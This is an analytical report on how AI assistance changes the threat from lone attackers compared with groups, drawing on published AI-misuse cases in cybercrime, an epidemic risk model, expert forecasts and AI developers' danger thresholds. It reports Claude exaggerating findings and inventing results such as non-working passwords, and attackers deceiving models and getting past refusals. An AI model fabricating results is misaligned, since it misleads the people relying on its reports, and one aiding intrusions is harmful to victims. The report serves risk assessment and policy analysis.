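Checking the AI's work used up some of the time it saved. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work. Experienced hackers can catch these errors more easily than beginners.

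The group had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work. Its sustained activity set off Anthropic's detection systems in mid-September 2025, and Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts.

### Cases from 2026

Several companies have since published comparable cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, reported another case in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), and Google's Threat Intelligence Group described a planned mass attack in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

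| Attackers | Scale | What AI did | What people did | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person or a very small group, with low to medium skill | Over 600 devices in more than 55 countries | Wrote plans, tools and commands | Ran the tools and moved on when they failed | The attacker left files on a public server |
| One political hacktivist | 42 targets, at least 14 breached | Ran much of the scouting and helped build the software | Chose the targets and published the data | Anthropic's investigation |
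| A Chinese-speaking team that included two undergraduates | About 50 targets | Searched for software flaws around the clock | Developed the system and took part in break-ins | Anthropic's investigation |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective | One breach exposed data from about 200 client organizations | Nearly all the work in one large theft | Set goals, sold data and extorted victims | Anthropic's investigation |
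| A suspected Russian state group | More than 20 targets | Helped at every stage, often automatically | Chose targets and adjusted the automation | Anthropic's investigation |
| Criminals working together | Google may have stopped the attack in time | Helped find and exploit an unknown flaw | Planned a mass attack | Google's analysis of the attack code |

The first case in the table shows how much AI can add and where it stops helping. From January 11 to February 18, 2026, the attacker got into about 15 firewalls a day. Firewalls protect an organization's network, but the owners of these had secured them with weak passwords. AWS found that the attacker largely failed at anything beyond the simplest methods. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when a network differed from the plan. So many devices were poorly protected that the attacker could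 move on to another target.

The hacktivist's results are harder to attribute to easy targets. This person got into a third of the 42 organizations, partly through a previously unknown software flaw that Claude helped to exploit. The hacktivist also built a search service with tens of millions of personal records, which let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement. Anthropic doesn't show what the hacktivist could have built without AI, but few individuals could have done all this work in about a month.

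Anthropic argues that criminals and state hackers now differ mainly in their intentions, because AI gives both access to the same advanced capabilities. CyberScoop drew a similar lesson in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. There is good evidence that criminals and state hackers use similar methods, but similar methods needn't produce equally valuable results. The Russian group stole plans for drone technology and messages from government officials, which are worth most to a state with analysts and an army. In the 2025 espionage campaign, the Chinese group apparently passed its access to other teams for longer-term spying, whereas a lone hacker has no other team to continue the work.

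More automation doesn't necessarily mean more harm. Anthropic notes that people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins. In all its cases, people made the decisions that mattered most to them, including whom to attack and how to profit.

### What AI companies can see

Anthropic chose these cases because they were new or notable, and it warns that they aren't typical. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses a broader set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 69% used Claude to develop hacking tools and other resources, but only 6.5% used it to move through a network after breaking in. Most of these people were therefore still using AI to prepare attacks.

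Guru and colleagues scored each account by the user's threat profile, Claude's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain part of the increase. Technical skill correlated at only 0.28 with the rest of the score, accounting for about 8% of the variation. This fits the idea that AI gives unskilled people serious help, but the score doesn't measure how much AI helped because it involves no comparison with what users could do without it.

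The 832 accounts are also a selective sample, because Guru and colleagues used only accounts with enough detail to classify, and Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers may use different AI models at different stages, so one company may see only part of an operation. The attacker in the AWS case used at least two commercial services.

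Evidence from outside a developer's records helps with this problem. Google Threat Intelligence Group doesn't believe the criminals in its case used Google's model, Gemini, but telltale features in their code make it highly confident they used some AI model. AWS learned about its attacker from files the attacker had left exposed. But like company records, such evidence mostly reveals careless attackers. If groups hide their activity better than individuals do, the published cases overstate the share of lone hackers.

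AI companies also have mixed incentives. Publishing a case can make a company look vigilant and help it sell AI for cyber defence, but it also reveals that criminals got past its safeguards. The companies probably have good evidence of the intrusions, since they can examine the logs and contact victims, but their claims about what the attackers could have done without AI rely much more on judgement.

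### What the cybercrime model adds

Murray and colleagues found no consistent advantage for weak or strong attackers in their models. They estimated that AI from the autumn of 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest relative increase for amateurs who use deceptive emails to redirect company payments.

Expected damage fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, in which criminals lock or steal data and demand payment. Language models produced these estimates on the reasoning that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the estimates also had narrower ranges than the original figures, which lowered the averages. The falls may therefore partly reflect the method, and they are weak evidence that AI makes strong attackers less dangerous.

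Nine cybersecurity specialists estimated the effect of AI for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. They revised their estimates after discussing their disagreements. They estimated a much larger increase in damage than the language models did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The language models' estimates for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low as well.

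Murray and colleagues also compared attacks by similar ransomware crews on small and large companies. With AI, more crews attacked small companies, and they succeeded much more often. The number of crews attacking large companies barely changed, and successful attacks on those companies rose only modestly. This resembles the AWS case, in which AI helped someone reach many more easy targets but not harder ones.

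The number of attempts per attacker was not the main source of change in any scenario. The language models' reasons included a greater risk of attracting the police and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks. A crew that can break in faster may therefore not attack proportionally more often.

The modelled increases are probably too large because the models leave out improvements in defence. The models also assume that attackers have full access to AI's dangerous capabilities, which probably inflates the increases further if safeguards work. On the other hand, AI has become much more capable since the autumn of 2025.

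### Trust, reputation and getting paid

The ransomware crews in these models are affiliates, who attack with software and services from a larger criminal operation and usually split the ransom with it. Other criminals specialize in stealing and selling passwords. A lone hacker is therefore less alone than a lone bomber, because he can buy much of what an organization would provide, as long as other criminals will deal with him.

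A would-be ransomware affiliate may find it harder to get accepted by a criminal group than to complete any technical step. The group has to worry that a newcomer is a police officer, a thief or an amateur who will get everyone caught. AI can improve the newcomer's code, but it can't give him a history of successful crimes or a friend who will vouch for him. It might even make acceptance harder, because once anyone can produce competent code, groups can learn less about a newcomer from his code and may rely more on personal recommendations.

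Someone with AI could write his own ransomware without a group. Anthropic reported in 2025 that people with few technical skills had done so, and that one seller was offering AI-made ransomware. But being unknown makes it harder to get paid, because a victim who pays to keep data secret has to trust the criminal to delete it. A group with many past victims has a reason to keep that promise, since future victims may hear if it doesn't, while a stranger could take the money and disappear.

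Suppose a known group and an unknown individual each break into 20 companies and demand $200,000 from each. If the group's reputation leads a quarter of its victims to pay, while only one in 20 pays the individual, the group collects $1 million and the individual $200,000. If AI then doubles the number of break-ins for both, the group gains another $1 million, five times what the individual gains from the same technical help.

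Criminals also have to turn a ransom into money they can spend without revealing who they are. A chatbot can explain money laundering, but it can't replace an accomplice who accepts the payment and passes it on. An established group may already have such accomplices. AI can still take over some of the work. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal operation that used bots to open verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, then kept the accounts for later use.

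These barriers protect much less against people who don't want money. The hacktivist didn't need to join a criminal group, earn victims' trust or launder anything, because the aim was to publish the data. Someone who wanted to destroy data out of anger or political conviction wouldn't need to do those things either. Groups therefore have an advantage in cybercrime partly because they are better at profiting from it, and a lone attacker with a political motive may gain more from AI than a lone extortionist with the same skills.

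### How much carries over to physical attacks

Hackers, like fraudsters, can make thousands of attempts, while most lone attackers try a physical attack only once, so AI's effects show up sooner in computer crime. An AI agent also usually gets the result of a command within seconds, and can try something else if the command failed. Testing a weapon takes time and materials, can attract the police and may kill the person doing it, so AI's mistakes are much more serious in physical attacks. Claude's invented passwords wasted the Chinese group's time, but a comparable mistake about explosives could end the project.

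AI makes the tasks it can't do more important, and this is the lesson from cybercrime that applies best to other attacks. In cybercrime, those tasks include choosing worthwhile targets, gaining other criminals' trust and collecting the money. In a physical attack, they include most of the work of acquiring materials and carrying out the attack, so the cyber cases are a poor guide to how much a lone bomber gains from AI. They are more useful for judging how much AI helps with planning and research, which people do on a computer for any kind of attack.

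Physical attacks would become more like hacking only if software could control the machines that do the work and attackers could get those machines without attracting attention. Drones are the closest example. Kempkey and colleagues cite figures showing that drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. They attribute the spread of such methods so far to people passing skills on to one another, not to AI. If AI could fly a cheap drone to a target as well as a trained pilot, a lone attacker would no longer need the pilot's tacit knowledge but would still need the drone and a weapon to put on it.

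Laboratories that run experiments for customers could have a similar effect in biology, because the customer wouldn't need to do the work by hand. But the laboratory's staff could check who the customer was and what the experiment was for, which would give them a chance to stop an attacker, as the people who supply materials sometimes can today.

Some cyberattacks can already cause physical damage. One ShinyHunters affiliate claimed he could control electric-car chargers in people's homes. Murray and colleagues considered amateur attacks on critical infrastructure too unrealistic to model, and assigned their two scenarios about electricity networks to leading state hackers. For the larger network, the language models estimated that the AI of autumn 2025 could give little help with the most sophisticated steps, but that a system able to solve every task in two hacking benchmarks probably could.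 If such help reached individuals, a lone actor could do large-scale physical harm by attacking infrastructure, without having to build or deliver a weapon.

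## Risk models, expert forecasts and developers' danger thresholds

A lone actor might also do large-scale harm with a virus that spreads from person to person. No terrorist has caused an epidemic, so nobody can measure how much AI changes the chance of one. Researchers have to estimate the effect with models and surveys, and AI companies have to decide in advance which capabilities call for stronger safeguards.

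### Six factors

Righetti estimates the yearly chance that a lone actor causes an epidemic, meaning an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. He starts with the number of people who have the relevant education and enough money for the equipment, and multiplies it by five other factors:

- the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory if nobody interfered
- the share of those who could also overcome practical obstacles, such as getting materials and avoiding the police
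- the share who would try in a given year
- the chance that a released virus causes an epidemic
- the number of people the epidemic kills

Multiplying all the factors except the last gives the yearly chance of an epidemic. For example, Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people worldwide have a doctorate in laboratory biology and could afford the equipment, and that 20% of them could make the virus, which leaves 30,000. Two thirds of those would get past the practical obstacles, which leaves 20,000. If 0.3 in every million try in a given year, one of these 20,000 makes an attempt about once every 170 years. One release in five causes an epidemic, so the yearly chance is about 0.12%.

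Righetti then supposes that AI passes two capability thresholds before anyone adds new safeguards. AI passes the first if, in a controlled trial, it adds ten percentage points to the share of science graduates who can make a known virus within three months. It passes the second if, in another trial, it enables science graduates to write attack plans that expert judges give an average of 7 out of 9. Teams with only the internet scored 3.5 in RAND's trial.

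In his simulations, AI raises the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. The 90% ranges are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% before AI and from 0.15% to about 13% with it, so today's risk could be higher than his best estimate of the risk with AI.

Multiplying his rounded central values for each level of education shows how much of the risk comes from each level. In cells with two figures, the second is for AI that has passed both thresholds.

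| | Biology PhDs | Science graduates | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million | |
| Could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% | |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 33% | 33% | |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 | |
| Chance that a release causes an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% | |
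| **Yearly chance of an epidemic** | **0.12% → 0.24%** | **0.04% → 0.87%** | **0.01% → 0.26%** | **0.17% → 1.4%** |
| **Share of the total** | **70% → 18%** | **23% → 63%** | **8% → 19%** | |

The totals are close to the simulated figures. Righetti's table labels the row on practical obstacles as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but his text defines it as the share who succeed, and his other tables use it that way. Read literally, the label would put biology PhDs' share of today's risk at about 36% instead of 70%. Some of his tables give 26% instead of 33% for people without a biology PhD, which would change the totals to 0.16% and 1.1%.

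Today most of the risk comes from biology PhDs, although science graduates outnumber them by more than 100 to 1. AI doubles the risk from PhDs but multiplies the risk from science graduates by 22, so the PhDs' share of the risk shrinks.

### Where the increase comes from

The 22-fold increase assumes that AI makes science graduates 11 times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and doubles the number who try, because more people attempt something that looks feasible. If AI didn't affect how many people try, the total would rise to about 0.8% instead of 1.4%, so nearly half of the added risk depends on a guess about motivation.

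Motivation is also one of the hardest factors to estimate. For science graduates, Righetti estimates between 0.003 and 0.3 attempts per million people a year, a hundredfold range. He reached his central figure partly by comparing epidemic terrorism with other rare crimes, such as attempts to assassinate American presidents.

Righetti's model keeps the share of people who overcome practical obstacles the same, even though AI help with those obstacles is one of his two thresholds. He assumes that two effects roughly cancel out. AI makes the obstacles easier to overcome, but it also lets less capable people reach them. In effect, AI in the model mostly closes the gap in technical knowledge, while acquisition and staying undetected remain about as hard as before.

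Righetti estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year before AI and 14,000 with it. These are the medians of his simulations, and the averages are higher. With his average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, a 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic before AI gives nearly 4,000 deaths a year, and a 1.05% chance with AI gives about 26,000.

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, reviewed the model in spring 2025. Their median estimates were slightly lower, at 0.1% before AI and 0.6% with it. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, which probably pulled their answers towards his, but some of their ranges for the same factor still didn't overlap. The experts also expected AI to add fewer capable people than Righetti did. Their median estimate of the number who could make a known virus rose from 75,000 to 350,000, while his rose from 89,000 to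 981,000.

### Few people keep going

Righetti focuses on non-experts because skilled people and groups with moderate resources can plausibly make a dangerous virus already. Most attackers give up before they have learned much. Righetti estimates that, of those who work for at least a month, 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six months, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. He based this on terrorist case studies, Gill and colleagues' data on lone actors and a survey. As a rough check, he looked at how long people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships.

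In the survey, the median respondent gave a science graduate a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months of work, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. Few people would keep going for a year, but those who did would account for 63% of the expected successes. Righetti concludes that AI would have to speed up beginners a great deal within their first three to six months to have a large effect. If it shortened a year's work to three months, four times as many people would keep going long enough to do it.

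This is a stronger reason to expect AI to help lone actors than groups, because groups can replace members who lose interest.

Lone actors seem to have more time than groups before the police catch them. Righetti cites American research by Smith and colleagues (2015), which found that lone actors averaged 1,900 days between their first preparations and their arrest, compared with 370 days for terrorist groups. It's unclear how much of that time the lone actors spent preparing. But if most of them have years available and stop after a few months, boredom and discouragement probably end more projects than the police do, and AI could reduce both.

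### Why the model can't rank lone actors and groups

Righetti's model deliberately excludes organized groups. Its limit of five people rules out Aum, and he says well-resourced groups and state programmes need their own analysis. He chose non-expert lone actors largely because they have the most to gain, so citing his result as evidence that they gain more than groups would be circular.

Righetti's choice of weapon also favours lone actors. He notes that al-Qaeda and the Islamic State steered their scientists towards weapons that don't spread from person to person, such as chemicals and anthrax. These are less likely to kill a group's own supporters. Groups have a clearer advantage with large quantities of weaponized anthrax, which lone actors could not plausibly produce. Righetti thinks such quantities could kill as many people as an epidemic.

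Comparing groups with lone actors would require estimates like the following, which are invented. Suppose ten groups have the scientists and money to attempt an epidemic. Each has a one in 200 chance of trying in a given year and, if it tries, a 20% chance of making and releasing a virus. A fifth of releases cause an epidemic. Together, the groups create a 0.2% yearly chance of an epidemic. If AI doubles their chance of success, that risk rises by 0.2 percentage points, compared with about 1.2 points for the lone actors in the table.

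Lone actors and groups would add the same amount if there were 60 such groups instead of ten, or if each of the ten were six times as likely to try. That factor of six is small compared with Righetti's hundredfold range for how often science graduates would try.

### Other expert estimates

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, included groups in its 2024 report *The near-term impact of AI on biological misuse*. According to Righetti, who cites its figures, the report drew on 12 experts' judgements of different actors' current chances of success with biological weapons.

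| Type of actor | CLTR's description | Chance of success | Largest possible relative uplift, from the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | Remote | 0–5% | 40 times |
| Highly skilled individuals | Likely | 55–75% | About 1.5 times |
| Somewhat capable groups | Realistic possibility | 40–50% | About 2.2 times |

The last column shows how far each actor's chance could rise before reaching 100%. By this measure, novices have far more room for relative uplift than groups do. But the measure doesn't predict how much AI would help either of them. AI might raise a group's chance from 45% to 70% while leaving a novice's at 3%.

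Surprisingly, the experts rated groups below skilled individuals. Groups may find it harder to stay hidden, or the experts may have pictured a group without the right specialist, like Aum. Wording may also explain part of the difference. The percentages match the bands that British intelligence analysts attach to phrases such as "realistic possibility" and "likely", which are adjacent on their scale, so the two ratings may have been close.

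CLTR's figure for skilled individuals is also much higher than Righetti's 20% for biology PhDs, perhaps partly because Righetti's estimate allows for people who give up early.

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people would be in 2028. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. The institute describes the study as the largest yet of expert views on the subject.

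The question covered any epidemic that people cause, so the answers don't show how much of the increase would come from lone actors. Subtracting Righetti's 0.15% from the survey's 0.3% wouldn't show how much comes from groups, states and laboratory accidents, because the two figures use different death tolls and come from different people.

These sources also overlap, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Righetti used both CLTR's figures and the institute's survey to estimate his factors, and he recruited his five superforecasters from survey respondents who had given high-quality answers.

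The institute later tested how well forecasters could predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. According to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the median forecaster expected 12% of participants to complete the core tasks without AI and 27% to do so with it. In the trial, about 7% completed them without AI and about 5% with it. Superforecasters' predictions were more accurate than those of specialists in biosecurity or virology.

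This is a reason to distrust expert forecasts of how much AI helps beginners, at least when the forecasts are high. The median forecaster expected AI to add 15 percentage points, more than the 10 points in Righetti's laboratory threshold, although the trial's separate tasks differed from his test. After seeing the results, most forecasters lowered their estimates of the 2028 risk only slightly. That may be reasonable, since the trial tested models from 2025 and today's are much better.

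### Wider access and a higher ceiling

In 2023, biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink wrote that AI could increase the danger by giving more people the abilities that experts already have, or by increasing the maximum harm that even the best experts could do. He expected chatbots mainly to do the first, and specialized tools for designing proteins and other biological molecules mainly to do the second.

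If AI gives more people access to expertise, it should help lone actors most, because they are more likely to lack it. If AI extends what experts can do, it should help well-funded teams most, since they can make and test a new design. This is only a rough pattern, since some lone actors are experts and some groups have no scientists.

Righetti models a higher ceiling with a third threshold, at which AI can help discover a virus that expert judges think is likely to spread about as well as COVID-19 did. The number of people who could make a virus stays at 981,000, and the yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from about 1% to 1.3%. But expected deaths rise from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, mainly because he assumes each epidemic would kill four times as many people on average.

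In his model, raising the ceiling adds about 38,000 expected deaths a year, and the wider access that comes before it adds about 12,000. Counting how many more people become capable can therefore miss most of the harm. These figures do not mean that experts are three times as dangerous as novices, since the model lets every lone actor use the new design.

### Where AI companies draw the line

AI companies use a similar distinction when deciding which models need stronger safeguards. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on July 8, 2026, sets separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. So does the *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union.

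The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in 2024, had one level for amateurs and another for experts. The September 2025 version has a single level for CBRN weapons, based on the attacker's resources.

| Company and date | Help to people with less training or money | Help to experts or well-resourced teams |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help to individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds in making and using chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team can develop novel weapons without recruiting a world-leading specialist |
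| OpenAI, May 2026 | Meaningful help to novices in creating known biological or chemical threats | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or AI with the right equipment can make a biological one without human help |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | No separate level |

None of these thresholds depends on whether someone acts alone. Anthropic's lower threshold covers "individuals or groups", so an insurgency with hundreds of fighters but no scientists would fall under it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI describe the less capable user much as Righetti describes his science graduates, so his 1% is a rough estimate of the yearly risk at that level without safeguards. He has no equivalent figure for well-resourced teams.

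Anthropic and OpenAI also compare AI help with older tools rather than today's. OpenAI's baseline for novices is the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's example of a baseline for novel weapons is a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. This is sensible, because if a company compared each model only with the one before it, a series of models that each added a little help might never cross a threshold.

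Experts who want to make known weapons fall between the two thresholds. A team of trained biologists, for example, is too skilled for the lower threshold, and a known weapon isn't novel enough for the higher one. OpenAI puts "minor uplift" to experts in its lowest tier. Yet Chan and colleagues think a modest improvement to a capable team could matter most in absolute terms. Safeguards built for novices would probably block many of the experts' questions too, because a chatbot usually can't identify who is asking.

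Anthropic changed its higher threshold in version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect on May 26, 2026. The threshold used to refer to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms and policies. To meet it, a model must now be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet. A model that greatly sped up a moderately resourced team without replacing a top specialist might have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

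Anthropic also recommends different safeguards for the two thresholds. At the lower one, developers should show that individual users and fairly small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe. At the higher one, even attackers with plenty of money and staff should be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably. However, Anthropic says it can't commit to all its industry-wide recommendations alone. For the higher threshold, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as those against novices to a wider range of uses.

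These categories are based on the assumption that people who know little biology are also bad at bypassing safeguards. Boko Haram's AI teams are a counterexample, since they would count as beginners in a laboratory but knew how to get past refusals.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches a "High" threshold, and also during development for one that reaches a "Critical" threshold. NTI's *Risky Business* describes how OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology as a precaution, and named help to novices and help to experts as separate risks. By August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI was still using it on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach a Critical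 threshold, in cybersecurity.

At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The difference in skill between novices and experts then matters much less. The same would be true of a system that could make a biological weapon without human help, although a lone actor would still need the laboratory equipment.

Most actual attacks fall outside these frameworks because they are too small or too conventional. OpenAI's governance framework defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Anthropic limits its framework to catastrophic risks and leaves lesser harms to its usage policy and other research. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge killed eight people, too few to meet OpenAI's definition. Boko Haram's attacks have killed far more in total, but help with motorcycles, tactics or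 captured guns wouldn't cross a threshold for chemical or biological weapons.
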